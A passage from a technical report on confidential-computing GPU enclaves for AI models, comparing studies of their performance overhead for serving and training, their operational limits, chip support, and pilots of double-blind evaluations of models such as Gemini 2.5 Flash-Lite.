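At the end of each step, the GPU sends the new tokens, a few bytes of text, back to the CPU. An engine normally requests this copy and prepares the next step while the copy is in progress. In confidential mode, the request doesn't return until the copy has finished. The engine can't start preparing the next step until then, so the GPU soon runs out of work.

Asad and Grunseid saw this when they ran a standard version of SGLang, another open-source engine, with an 8-billion-parameter model on one B200. Overhead was 34% with 16 simultaneous requests and 39% with 64. At 64 requests, the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%, and its power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts. Someone monitoring only power use can mistake this drop for better efficiency.

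By contrast, Nemotron, a 120-billion-parameter model, lost only 1.7 to 2.8% on the same kind of GPU. Its design requires each step to finish before the next starts, even in normal mode, so the enclave had no overlap between steps to remove.

The fix is to move the waiting to a separate worker thread, which frees the engine's main thread to prepare the next step. With this and related patches, Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of less than 1% on one GPU with up to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median overhead was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. These tests used a 72-billion-parameter model, and larger models have lower overhead anyway, so comparing these results with the 34 to 39% somewhat overstates the patches' benefit. But Asad and Grunseid also report that the worker thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching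 normal mode, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from the patches.

Yin and Wang found a different cause of the slowdown in vLLM. They profiled a 27-billion-parameter model on one B300 with 128 simultaneous requests, where confidential mode raised the time per token from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds. Nearly all of the increase came from about six small copies to the GPU in each step. Each copy took 1.39 milliseconds instead of 0.03, so together they added about 8.1 milliseconds per step. The 185 launches from the previous example would add only 2.2 milliseconds. The two studies used different models and batch sizes, so each explanation may well be right for its own setup. Operators would have to profile their own engine to know which applies.

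The simplest remedy that Yin and Wang tried was a single setting that stops vLLM from attempting to overlap its steps:

| vLLM setting | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap on (the default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| Overlap off | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

Turning overlap off closes 57% of the gap between confidential mode and the best normal result. The same change slows the server by 8% in normal mode, so an operator who moves a configuration tuned for normal mode to an enclave will have overlap on when it should be off.

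Yin and Wang also wrote a 30-line patch that adds a worker thread. With 512 simultaneous requests, it raised throughput in confidential mode from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens a second, against 6,020 in normal mode. That is a rise from 83% to 92% of normal throughput, which closes about half of the gap. Yin and Wang write in their abstract that the patch "recovers up to 92%", and elsewhere they mistakenly describe this as 92% of the gap. They lost access to the machine before they could repeat the test, but a version of the patch also helped on an H200, by 6 to 7%.

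*PipeLLM* (2024), an earlier approach, hides the encryption time by predicting which data the GPU will request next and encrypting it while the GPU is still computing. On an H100, this kept overhead below 19.6% for models of 13 to 175 billion parameters. Newer patches do better by reducing the number of times the engine has to wait.

NVIDIA has contributed its own fixes to SGLang and related software, including one for choosing between versions of a kernel. An engine normally times each version and keeps the fastest, but confidential mode restricts the usual timers because precise timings could reveal something about the work. The engine may then choose a slow version based on meaningless measurements. The patched software uses a different clock.

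Some popular optimisations still increase the overhead of running in an enclave. In speculative decoding, the engine predicts several tokens ahead and the model checks them together, which normally saves time but requires extra communication between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

### Traffic between GPUs

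A model too large for one GPU has a second source of overhead, the traffic between GPUs. With *tensor parallelism*, the engine divides each layer's weights among several GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the layer's result, and the GPUs then add their parts together in an operation called an all-reduce. They repeat the all-reduce in every layer for every token, and on Blackwell they send this traffic over encrypted NVLink.

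Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced NVLink's bandwidth on four B200s by 11 to 18%, depending on which part of the GPU moved the data. All-reduce bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 GB a second, a drop of 16%, although their table lists it as 10%. Small messages slowed down more, with the typical delay rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

Verma and Drean measured this delay at 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on B300s and 9 to 13 on H200s. NVLink traffic on H200s is in plaintext, so encryption may not be the main cause. They attribute the delay to setup work in NVIDIA's firmware, which engine developers can't change. On Blackwell, encryption also prevents the switches from adding up results, because they no longer receive plaintext.

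The total overhead is still modest for a well-tuned engine. Asad and Grunseid used patched SGLang to serve MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. Overhead was about 3% across eight B200 GPUs and 1.5% across four. The four-GPU setup also delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput, so splitting this model across eight GPUs would have been wasteful even without an enclave.

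The length of the answers mattered more. With 1,024-token prompts and 32 simultaneous requests on eight GPUs, overhead varied as follows:

| Tokens in each answer | Overhead |
| --- | --- |
| 256 | 14.4% |
| 512 | 10.1% |
| 1,024 | 7.0% |
| 2,048 | 1.1% |

During prefill, the GPUs exchange partial results for every token of the prompt at once, and the encrypted links slow this exchange. During decode, they exchange results for only one token per request, and much of the delay overlaps with the time the GPU spends reading weights from its memory. Longer answers spend a smaller share of their total time in prefill, so a chatbot that writes essays would slow down proportionally less than a classifier that reads a document and replies with one word.

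Each figure in the table comes from a single run, and results vary by about two percentage points between runs. The last row was 4.8% in another series of tests. The figure of about 3% comes from Asad and Grunseid's repeated tests of that setting, which they ran five times in each mode on two occasions.

How longer prompts affect overhead depends on how the engine divides the work among GPUs. When two GPUs shared each attention layer of MiniMax-M2.7, overhead grew from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. For Qwen3.5-397B, the engine gave each GPU its own requests to run through the attention layers, and overhead shrank from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. Because the tests used different models, they don't fully isolate the effect of dividing the work differently, but the results are consistent with all-reduce traffic being responsible.

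The owner of the trillion-parameter model can't avoid this cost, because the weights alone would fill four B300s and a server also needs memory for the requests it is processing. But the owner can choose how to divide the model, and has good reason to test several arrangements in confidential mode before settling on one.

### Why the results disagree

The serving engine's version probably affects overhead most. *An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park and Thans, 2026), from Virginia Tech and MIT, found an overhead of 1 to 13% for vLLM and 3 to 66% for SGLang. In Verma and Drean's tests, vLLM did much worse than SGLang, but they used a version of SGLang that NVIDIA had patched for confidential mode.

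Measurements of NVIDIA's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, show a similar spread. Schambach and colleagues, some of whom work for the enclave-software company Scontain, ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one H200 with an early version of the engine. They reported a throughput overhead of 63% for single requests, falling to 35% for batches of 64. With a much newer version on Blackwell, Verma and Drean saw decode latency rise by as little as 1%.

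Larger batches can raise or lower overhead. Verma and Drean served Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with unpatched vLLM. The time between tokens rose by 118% for a single request with a short prompt, and by 49% for 32 requests with long prompts. On patched SGLang, Asad and Grunseid found that overhead instead grew with batch size, from undetectable with up to eight requests to 5.4% with 64. In the unpatched engine, most of the cost is fixed per step, so a larger batch spreads it over more tokens. The patches remove most of that fixed cost. The remaining overhead comes from NVLink traffic, which takes up more of each step as the batch grows.

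Faster GPUs can lose a larger percentage of their performance to the enclave. Yin and Wang found that the same workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a cheaper Blackwell card, and about 26% on a B300. The B300 finishes its arithmetic sooner, but crossings take just as long, so they make up a larger share of each step. The B300 was still much faster overall.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested one H100 on Google Cloud for Anonym, part of Mozilla. They sent requests at a fixed rate to two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters. In confidential mode, the wait for the first token grew by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. They reported throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they calculated these as a share of throughput in confidential mode. As a share of throughput in normal mode, which the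 other studies use, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

The Mozilla team also found that confidential mode can suddenly make a busy server much slower to respond. With 32 requests in progress, the larger model's typical wait for a first token was 2.9 seconds in normal mode and 20.8 in confidential mode. The confidential server had reached its limit of 0.84 requests a second and a queue was forming, while the normal one still had spare capacity. With 40 or 50 requests, both servers were full and the difference shrank to 9.7%. Park and Thans likewise found that latency often worsened about twice as much as throughput. An operator who plans only for the average loss could have too little capacity at the busiest hour.

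Enclaves slow serving less when the load is light. Yin and Wang measured a loss of only 1.1% for GPT-OSS-120B at 1.19 requests per second, because the GPU had idle time. When they kept the GPU busy, other models lost between 13 and 27%, and mixture-of-experts models lost the most.

NVIDIA advertises that its GPU enclaves run at 98% of normal performance. Its published results cover Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 server with a patched version of SGLang, at seven levels of load and two prompt lengths. Performance fell by 1.0 to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%, and only two of the 14 settings reached 98%. NVIDIA says it also measured the time to the first token, but doesn't include it in the results table.

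| Study | Who the authors work for | GPUs | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asad and Grunseid | Enclave seller | 1 to 8 B200s | 1.5–3% for tuned multi-GPU serving; 34–39% on unpatched SGLang |
| NVIDIA | Chip maker | B300 server | 1.0–7.5% on patched SGLang |
| Verma and Drean | Enclave seller | Up to 8 B300s or H200s | Decode latency up by 1% to 118% |
| Yin and Wang | Enclave seller | Mainly 1 B300 | 13–27% on a busy server with vLLM |
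| Wang, Waqas and Smith | Mozilla | 1 H100 | 15–17.5%; latency up by 21–28% |
| Park and Thans | Universities | Not given in the summary | 1–13% on vLLM; 3–66% on SGLang |
| Schambach and colleagues | University, enclave seller and cloud company | 1 H200 | 35–63% on early TensorRT-LLM |

Sellers benefit from reporting low losses, and the lowest figures for tuned serving come from two of them, Confidential.ai and NVIDIA. No university study has yet reproduced those figures on Blackwell. Some of the highest figures here also come from sellers, Tinfoil and Phala, but both offer ways to reduce the loss, so high figures can benefit them too.

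To make up for an overhead $p$, an owner needs $1/(1-p)$ times as many GPUs. A service that runs on 1,000 GPUs in normal mode would need about 31 more at 3%, 351 more at 26%, and 639 more at 39%. At that scale, a few engineers who can patch the engine would quickly save more than they cost.

### Where "under 5%" comes from

People often put the overhead of GPU enclaves below 5%. The figure comes from *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU*, another Phala study, by Zhu, Yin and Zhou (2024). They tested one H100 with an AMD processor and a 2024 version of vLLM, and concluded that the overhead was below 5% for most typical queries.

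Their own results were more mixed than that. An 8-billion-parameter model lost 6.9% of its speed when it handled one request at a time and 3.2% at full load, and the wait for the first token grew by 19%. A 70-billion-parameter model showed no measurable loss, but it was producing only one token every 400 milliseconds, so an extra millisecond or two per token would be too small to notice.

That estimate was fair for its time. *Confidential LLM Inference*, a 2025 ETH Zurich study by Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, independently measured losses of 4 to 8% on a single H100, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. The researchers also ran models entirely on Intel processors in confidential virtual machines, which avoids the link to a GPU. Throughput fell by less than 10% on one processor, but by 12 to 24% when a model was spread over two.

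*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), published in September, still cites earlier benchmarks for an overhead of less than 7%. Yin, who co-wrote the 2024 study, has since reported the 13 to 27% loss on Blackwell. Newer engines have also raised the loss on Hopper, because they finish each step faster and rely more on overlap. Yin and Wang measured an 11% loss on an H200, and the Mozilla study found a larger one on an H100.

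A current Blackwell server under steady load will probably lose roughly 1 to 8% of its speed in confidential mode if the engine has the patches for that mode and the answers aren't very short. Without the patches, the loss is more likely to be 13 to 40%, and a server that handles one request at a time can lose half its speed.

### Training

Training the most dangerous models inside an enclave, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest, is also slower. In each training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of examples, calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, and adjusts the weights. The steps are long and involve a lot of arithmetic, which should keep the overhead low, but the GPUs also have to exchange a lot of data.

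Asad and Grunseid trained two models on eight B200s. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in training, each step of a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds with the enclave on and 13.95 seconds in normal mode, an increase of 13%. For a mixture-of-experts model of similar size, the increase was 11%. With an 8-bit format, the first model's steps took 24% longer in the enclave. That format was slower than bf16 even in normal mode, so there was little reason to choose it on this system. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire overhead to encrypted traffic between the GPUs.

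Verma and Drean measured larger losses when they fine-tuned existing models, that is, trained them further on new data. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added ones:

| Model and GPUs | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s | 18.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s | 21.0% | 29.7% |

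LoRA does less arithmetic per step but needs nearly as much coordination, so fixed overhead takes up a larger share of its time. NVLink isn't encrypted on the H200s, so encrypted NVLink can't fully explain training slowdowns in general. Kernel launches and transfers between the CPU and GPU must also contribute. The two companies used different training software, which may explain why Confidential.ai's slowdowns were smaller.

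The ISPASS study found the same dependence on the size of each step. Yang and colleagues trained six image-recognition networks on one H100, without NVLink. Throughput fell by 24% on average with batches of 64 images, but by only 7.3% with batches of 1,024.

Each of these training runs used a single server. A frontier model trains on thousands of GPUs across many servers, and the links between those servers would add overhead that none of these studies measured.

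## Limits on loading, scaling and maintaining models in enclaves

The overheads above apply once the weights are in GPU memory. Loading the weights also takes longer in confidential mode, and operators lose some of the tools they normally use to spread a model across servers and keep it running.

### Loading a terabyte

A server can load its GPUs in parallel, because each has its own encrypted session with the CPU. Split over eight B200s, the trillion-parameter model's 1 TB comes to 125 GB each, which fits in a B200's 183 GB of usable memory. The loading time depends heavily on which of two rates from Asad and Grunseid applies:

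| Mode | Rate per GPU | Time for 125 GB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 51.6 GB/s | 2.4 s |
| Confidential, large copies to a single GPU | About 10 GB/s | 12.5 s |
| Confidential, reported with the four-GPU tests | 3.5 GB/s | 36 s |

They measured the 10 GB/s in an enclave with one GPU, using copies of 16 MB or more. The 3.5 GB/s comes from their discussion of traffic between four GPUs, which doesn't give the size of the copies or the number of GPUs receiving data at once. They don't explain the difference. Kernel launches are also slower in enclaves with several GPUs, so copies may be slower too. An operator with eight GPUs should therefore probably plan for the longer loading time.

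Extra CPU threads don't speed up copying to a GPU, because NVIDIA's software encrypts each GPU's traffic on about one processor core at a time. One core in this server could encrypt at most 13.9 GB a second. The copy rate to one GPU fell from 10.2 GB a second to 7.8 with eight threads and 5.4 with 16.

Smaller copies are also slower. Copies of 1 MB reached 7.2 GB a second, compared with 9.6 GB a second for copies of 64 MB. If the owner encrypted the weights in 1 MiB pieces, as in the earlier example, sending them to the GPU one by one would take about 17 seconds instead of 13. The loader can avoid this delay by decrypting a batch of pieces and copying them together.

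Programmers usually speed up loading with *pinned* memory, which the operating system locks in place so that the GPU can fetch from it directly. On a B300, Verma and Drean found that confidential mode cut the transfer rate for pinned memory from 55.7 GB a second to between 4 and 11. The rate for ordinary memory fell only from 19.2 to 15.0, so ordinary memory became the faster choice. At 15.0 GB a second, loading 125 GB would take a little over eight seconds. Verma and Drean suspect that NVIDIA hasn't optimised the pinned route for confidential mode.

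These differences may not matter much when a server starts from scratch. A 100-gigabit network connection takes 80 seconds to deliver 1 TB, and eight GPUs can together take in data more than twice as fast, even at 3.5 GB a second each. If the loader copies each piece to the GPU as it arrives, the network limits loading speed in both modes. The slower link to the GPU matters most when the weights are already in the server's main memory.

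Keeping the weights in memory can also require extra host memory. According to NVIDIA's operations guide (2025), older versions of QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machines, have a flaw that requires the host to have twice as much memory as it can give those machines. A virtual machine with 1 TB of memory for the weights would then need a host with 2 TB.

### Swapping models on one GPU

A company that offers many models may not have enough GPUs to keep them all loaded, so it swaps them in and out as requests arrive. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues at the University of Murcia and IBM Research tested this swapping in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025). Their virtual machine had one H100 GPU and served three models, one at a time. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and files of 16 to 27 GB.

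Each run lasted 20 minutes. The researchers varied the traffic (irregular, bursty, or rising to a peak and then falling), the deadline for each request, and the rule for grouping requests into batches. They ran every combination in both modes, with 50-token answers.

| Deadline | Requests on time, normal mode | Requests on time, confidential mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 seconds | 70% | 50% |
| 60 seconds | 85% | 70% |
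| 80 seconds | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Throughput was 45 to 70% higher in normal mode than in confidential mode. Almost all of the difference came from loading models onto the GPU. Once loaded, a model processed requests equally fast in both modes, and unloading took at most a hundredth of a second.

This is a harsh test, because the GPU spent less than half its time answering requests even in normal mode. The difference would hardly affect a service that loads one model and runs it for a week. Services that do swap models face a tradeoff in how they group requests. In the test, sizing batches to recent traffic met the most deadlines, but waiting for large batches gave much higher throughput because the GPU changed models less often per request.

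Asad and Grunseid advise keeping everything a model needs in GPU memory. Some engines save space by moving part of a mixture-of-experts model or the *key-value cache* (the intermediate results a model stores for each conversation) to main memory. In an enclave, every such move goes through the encrypted link.

### Serving and training across servers

Large clusters rely on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. NVIDIA doesn't support it in confidential mode, so data for a GPU in another server has to pass through a bounce buffer into the confidential virtual machine, which encrypts it again for the network. The receiving server then reverses the process.

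This makes it harder to run prefill and decode on separate servers, as some large services do. The prefill server has to send the key-value cache to the decode server before the answer can continue. If the cache for a long prompt is 10 GB, a 400-gigabit network card could deliver it directly in 0.2 seconds. In confidential mode, at about 10 GB a second, the cache takes one second to leave the first GPU and one more to enter the other, unless the software overlaps the two transfers. Asad and Grunseid point out the problem but didn't measure it.

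Training across servers involves such transfers in every step. The time they would add can be roughly estimated for the 41-billion-parameter model trained on one server, where a step took 15.8 seconds in confidential mode. If a second server trained its own copy on other data, the two servers would have to combine their gradients, the calculated adjustments to each weight. At two bytes per parameter, that is 82 GB, or about 10 GB per GPU in each direction. Moving it over the encrypted links would take about two seconds if nothing overlapped, compared with about 0.2 seconds for direct transfer. Those two seconds would add 13% to the step, on top of the overhead already measured.

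Within a server, confidential mode also disables *multicast*, a feature of NVIDIA's switches that speeds up the all-reduce. Normally the GPUs send their partial results to the switch, which adds them up and returns the total. Without that help they often pass the results around in a ring and do the additions themselves. With eight GPUs, each then sends

$$2 \times \frac{8-1}{8} = 1.75$$

times the size of its partial result, when sending it roughly once to the switch would have been enough. Verma and Drean's explanation is that Blackwell's switches receive only ciphertext. But NVIDIA's guide lists the multicast commands as unsupported in Hopper's eight-GPU mode as well, where the switches do handle plaintext, so encryption can't be the whole explanation.

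Losing multicast also affects operations other than addition. Some fast GPU programs combine several operations and use multicast for only one of them, but the engine turns off the whole program when multicast is missing. NVIDIA rewrote one of these programs for SGLang to use ordinary GPU memory instead. Models that spread their experts over several GPUs are affected less, because sending tokens to experts involves no addition.

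### One GPU or all of them

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, which describes software released in May 2026, rules out sharing a GPU in confidential mode through either Multi-Instance GPU, the partitioning feature that CENSUS couldn't turn on, or vGPU, which shares a GPU among virtual machines. A user in the forum thread *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU* noticed that NVIDIA's first white paper on the subject showed several tenants on one GPU, but the newer version did not.

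NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the same software require every GPU on a host to be in confidential mode, and any enclave with more than one GPU to have all of them. On an eight-GPU server, a model that needs three GPUs therefore occupies all eight. A 16 GB model takes up a whole B200, though its weights fill less than a tenth of the memory. The trillion-parameter model fills most of a server anyway, so these rules mainly raise the cost of protecting smaller models. Production use also requires a paid licence, though research and trials are free.

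### Finding faults without looking inside

Engineers normally diagnose a slow model with a profiler, which records how long each function on the GPU takes. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's profiler still starts, but its GPU tracing is disabled to avoid leaking timings. Asad and Grunseid found that CUDA's standard timer can report negative durations, so it is not a reliable substitute. NVIDIA (2025) said in its August release notes that a later version might support that timer, but still described it as inaccurate in its November operations guide.

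Engineers can still measure total throughput, record CPU activity, and read a separate clock on the GPU. A debug mode restores more detailed tracing, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, so a correctly configured key service won't release the data key. Engineers can instead profile the model with random numbers in place of its weights. The arithmetic takes about as long, though a mixture-of-experts model may send its tokens to different experts than it would with real weights.

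NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies an enclave with no remote login and no way to run commands from outside. Under NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, operators can see the enclave's health and capacity but not its prompts, weights or keys. These restrictions are sensible because anyone who could open a command line inside the enclave could copy the weights. But changing one setting may require an engineer to build a new image and get it approved.

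Asad and Grunseid found that a test could leave a GPU in a faulty state that required a restart to clear. The GPU appeared fully busy but ran more slowly and drew more power. An early test showed a 16% loss on a workload whose true overhead was 2%, so they rebooted between runs. They treat this as a benchmarking hazard rather than a normal overhead of running a service, but a service with the same fault would look busy and healthy on a dashboard.

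Session keys cause restarts too. The driver destroys the keys when it shuts down, and the GPU can't set up new ones until it has reset and wiped its memory, so NVIDIA tells operators to turn on a setting that keeps the driver loaded between programs. As of August 2025, neither Blackwell nor Hopper's eight-GPU mode could replace session keys while running, and operators using the Hopper mode had to shut down and relaunch the virtual machine to get new ones. The supply of nonces is also limited, and when it runs out, transfers fail and the application crashes. A server that runs for months therefore needs planned restarts, each with a new attestation, a new request to the HSM and another load of the weights.

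### What each update sets off

Enclaves turn routine updates into changes of security policy. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* sets out what has to happen after each kind of change, condensed here:

| What changes | What the operator has to redo |
| --- | --- |
| GPU firmware, driver or host kernel | Check that NVIDIA supports the combination; update the expected measurements before releasing keys |
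| Enclave image or serving engine | Measure the new version; approve the policy change; keep the old values in case of a rollback |
| Model files or data key | Register the new files; update the policy; retire the old key |
| Verifier, key service or HSM | Test that good enclaves get the key and bad ones don't; check the logs |

NVIDIA's template lists tests to confirm that the system refuses an altered image, a GPU outside confidential mode, expired verification data, and an attempt to run a command inside the enclave. An operator who tests only whether the model loads wouldn't notice a policy that had become too loose.

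CUDA programs can usually run on a somewhat older driver, but NVIDIA doesn't support this in confidential mode. A new version of the serving engine may therefore need a new driver, which changes the measurements again. Until the engine's developers adopt the patches that keep overhead low, someone also has to reapply and test those patches with every release.

NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that servers with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later can't return to 1.7.1 or earlier. Where a rollback is possible, NVIDIA's advice to preserve the old measurements seems to conflict with the earlier warning that retired enclaves should lose access to the key. The owner can follow both pieces of advice by keeping the old values on file but removing them from the active policy. During a gradual update, though, the policy has to accept both versions, so a security fix doesn't fully protect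 the weights until every server has it.

### Which chips offer confidential mode

NVIDIA offers the widest support. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* covers the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, including the cheaper RTX Pro 6000, whose memory chips are outside the processor's package. NVIDIA encrypts traffic to that memory, but not traffic to the HBM inside its larger GPUs.

Other makers' chips offered less support in early 2026, according to elsiejang1's survey of public documentation in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Any of them may have added support since.

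| Chip | Protection on the accelerator | What surrounds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin | Confidential mode with attestation | A confidential virtual machine |
| AMD Instinct | No enclave of its own | An AMD processor can bring it into a confidential virtual machine over an encrypted link |
| Google TPU v7 | Secure boot and a hardware root of trust, but no confidential mode | Confidential virtual machines on the CPU |
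| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | No equivalent of NVIDIA's confidential mode | AWS's own isolation, with attestation of the software before it decrypts the weights |

A Google representative confirmed the TPU's status at a workshop in October 2025 and said that more demand might get the feature onto the company's roadmap. An accelerator's ability to keep the host out of its memory, and to prove to a remote party that it is doing so, matters more than hardware memory encryption. The survey also stresses that Google's and Amazon's chips lack this encryption, but that is a poor test because NVIDIA's HBM isn't encrypted either.

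Several leading developers use more than one kind of chip. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's, Google's and NVIDIA's, and OpenAI has arranged to add chips from AMD and Broadcom to its NVIDIA fleet. A thief needs only one copy of the weights and will look for the easiest one to steal. Suppose a developer keeps the same model on three platforms, and the yearly chance of theft is 1% on two of them and 10% on the third. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing the model is

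$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.90 \approx 11.8\%$$

Making one of the safer platforms perfect lowers this only to 10.9%. Bringing the weakest platform down to 1% lowers it to about 3%.

The developer could instead keep its most sensitive models only on chips with a confidential mode. The key service can enforce this by releasing keys only to machines that supply a valid GPU report. However, the developer then can't move those models to its other chips when NVIDIA GPUs are scarce.

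### Removing the bounce buffer

TDISP, the standard that lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device into its trust boundary, should remove several of these limits. The device first locks its configuration. The virtual machine then checks the device's identity and settings before allowing it to access private memory. If the host later changes a protected setting, the device leaves its trusted state and loses that access.

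When hardware encrypts the PCIe traffic in place of a CPU core, loading and swapping should get faster, and the pinned-memory route should become useful again. If both the GPU and the network card support TDISP, Asad and Grunseid expect direct transfers between servers to work inside the trust boundary. TDISP wouldn't restore multicast on Blackwell, because the switches would still receive only ciphertext. It also wouldn't shorten the list of measurements to update, and the owner would have to verify the network card as well.

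NVIDIA describes Blackwell as the first GPU capable of this kind of protected input and output, but in June 2026 Asad and Grunseid reported that the necessary hardware and driver support had not yet shipped for their B200 system. The release notes for the next version of NVIDIA's container software list support for the B300 and a newer version of Ubuntu, but don't mention TDISP. Hopper predates the feature, so H100 and H200 GPUs will probably always need bounce buffers.

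## What the 2024 and 2026 pilot evaluations found

Most of these limits matter less for a short job on one GPU, such as some safety tests, than for a service that runs all year. When an outside evaluator tests a model, the developer wants to keep its weights secret from the evaluator, and the evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret from the developer. Two pilots have tried to protect both secrets inside one GPU enclave. The 2024 pilot used harmless stand-ins for the model and questions, while the 2026 pilot used a commercial Google model and unpublished questions.

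### Why each side has something to hide

A test question loses much of its value once it appears in training data, because the model may then recall the answer instead of working it out. Trask and colleagues, who describe the 2026 pilot in *Double Blind Evals*, cite one study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. Another study they cite found that leaked questions inflated the scores of larger models more, so the problem may be worst for the models that most need testing.

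MLCommons, an industry consortium, deals with this by splitting the prompts for its safety benchmark, AILuminate, into public and private sets. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language. The private prompts can still leak during a test, because an evaluator who uses the developer's ordinary online interface sends every prompt to the developer's servers in readable form.

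Developers usually promise not to store the prompts that outside evaluators use to test their models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written for Google DeepMind, says that "zero-logging" rules and contracts have long kept these prompts confidential. But evaluators have to trust the developer to keep its promise, and even an honest developer can log prompts by mistake and later train on them.

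The evaluator could instead ask for a copy of the weights and run the test on its own machines, but developers have good reason to refuse. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta had sent the model to approved researchers, and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

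Even when the questions are secret, a developer can cheat by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best one. Trask and colleagues also cite a developer that did this with 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. If each run needs the evaluator's approval, as it did in both pilots, the evaluator at least knows how many versions it has tested.

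### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, a US nonprofit, develops PySyft, software that lets outsiders run approved computations on data they can't see. In 2024 it tested PySyft in a GPU enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they believe this was the first practical test of an H100 enclave for an AI evaluation between two organisations.

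Neither side put a real secret at risk. Anthropic provided GPT-2, an openly published model from 2019, instead of one of its own models, and the institute hosted five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, instead of its confidential questions.

Each organisation ran its own PySyft server, and the enclave ran on Microsoft Azure with an AMD SEV-SNP processor and an H100. To connect the three, the organisations had to change their firewall rules and approve each route. The evaluation then went as follows:

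1. Each organisation loaded its asset and a mock version of it, which had the same format but invented contents.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mocks. The researcher submitted it with policies on what could go in, what could come out and when the code could run.
3. Staff at both organisations reviewed the code and policies. They could also check the enclave's attestation through Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services.
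4. Both organisations signed their approval, and their servers sent the real model and questions to the enclave over encrypted connections.
5. The enclave ran the code, returned the results to the researcher and shut down, deleting what remained.

The mocks let the researcher fix most bugs without seeing anything confidential, because code that works on invented questions in the right format should also work on the real ones. Both sides could also read a shared log of every action in the project.

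Writing and approving the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that:

$$\frac{71}{1{,}683} \approx 4.2\%$$

Human approval therefore took about 96% of the time, and Trask and colleagues concluded that future work should focus on shortening it. But the share was this high largely because the job was small. If a real evaluation kept the GPU busy for ten hours and approval still took 27 minutes, approval would take only about 4% of the time.

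A real evaluation would also have more code to review, and the reviewers might not all be free for the same call. The 28 minutes also exclude the time each organisation needed to authorise the pilot, which may well have been longer than everything else combined. Trask and colleagues listed this time as one of the things to assess but published no figure for it.

They acknowledged that the pilot was tiny and that everyone involved could see the model's architecture, because the approvers had to read all the code that would run. This was harmless for GPT-2, but a developer may consider a commercial model's architecture nearly as sensitive as its weights. OpenMined was working on *deferred execution*, in which the researcher writes instructions for a model without seeing its architecture, and the enclave later applies them to the real model.

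Splitting a larger model across many GPUs would add another risk, because the timing of messages between the GPUs could reveal something about the model's design, even to an observer who can't read the messages. The pilot used one GPU, so it couldn't test for this.

The approvers also had to deal with more technical detail than they wanted. On the call, participants said they wanted an indicator for an enclave's result similar to the lock icon that web browsers show for a secure connection, which spares users from reading the certificates behind it. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a design case study whose ideas informed the pilot, likewise treats institutions, rather than confidential computing, as the central challenge.

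### Gemini in an enclave

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside organisations had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, in an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI developers, used prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by the nonprofit OpenMined, says that the 2024 pilot had not achieved the central goal of protecting each side's actual secrets.

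AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them, whereas MLCommons' official test uses a set of evaluation models to judge answers. Singapore's prompts were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in that country's context.

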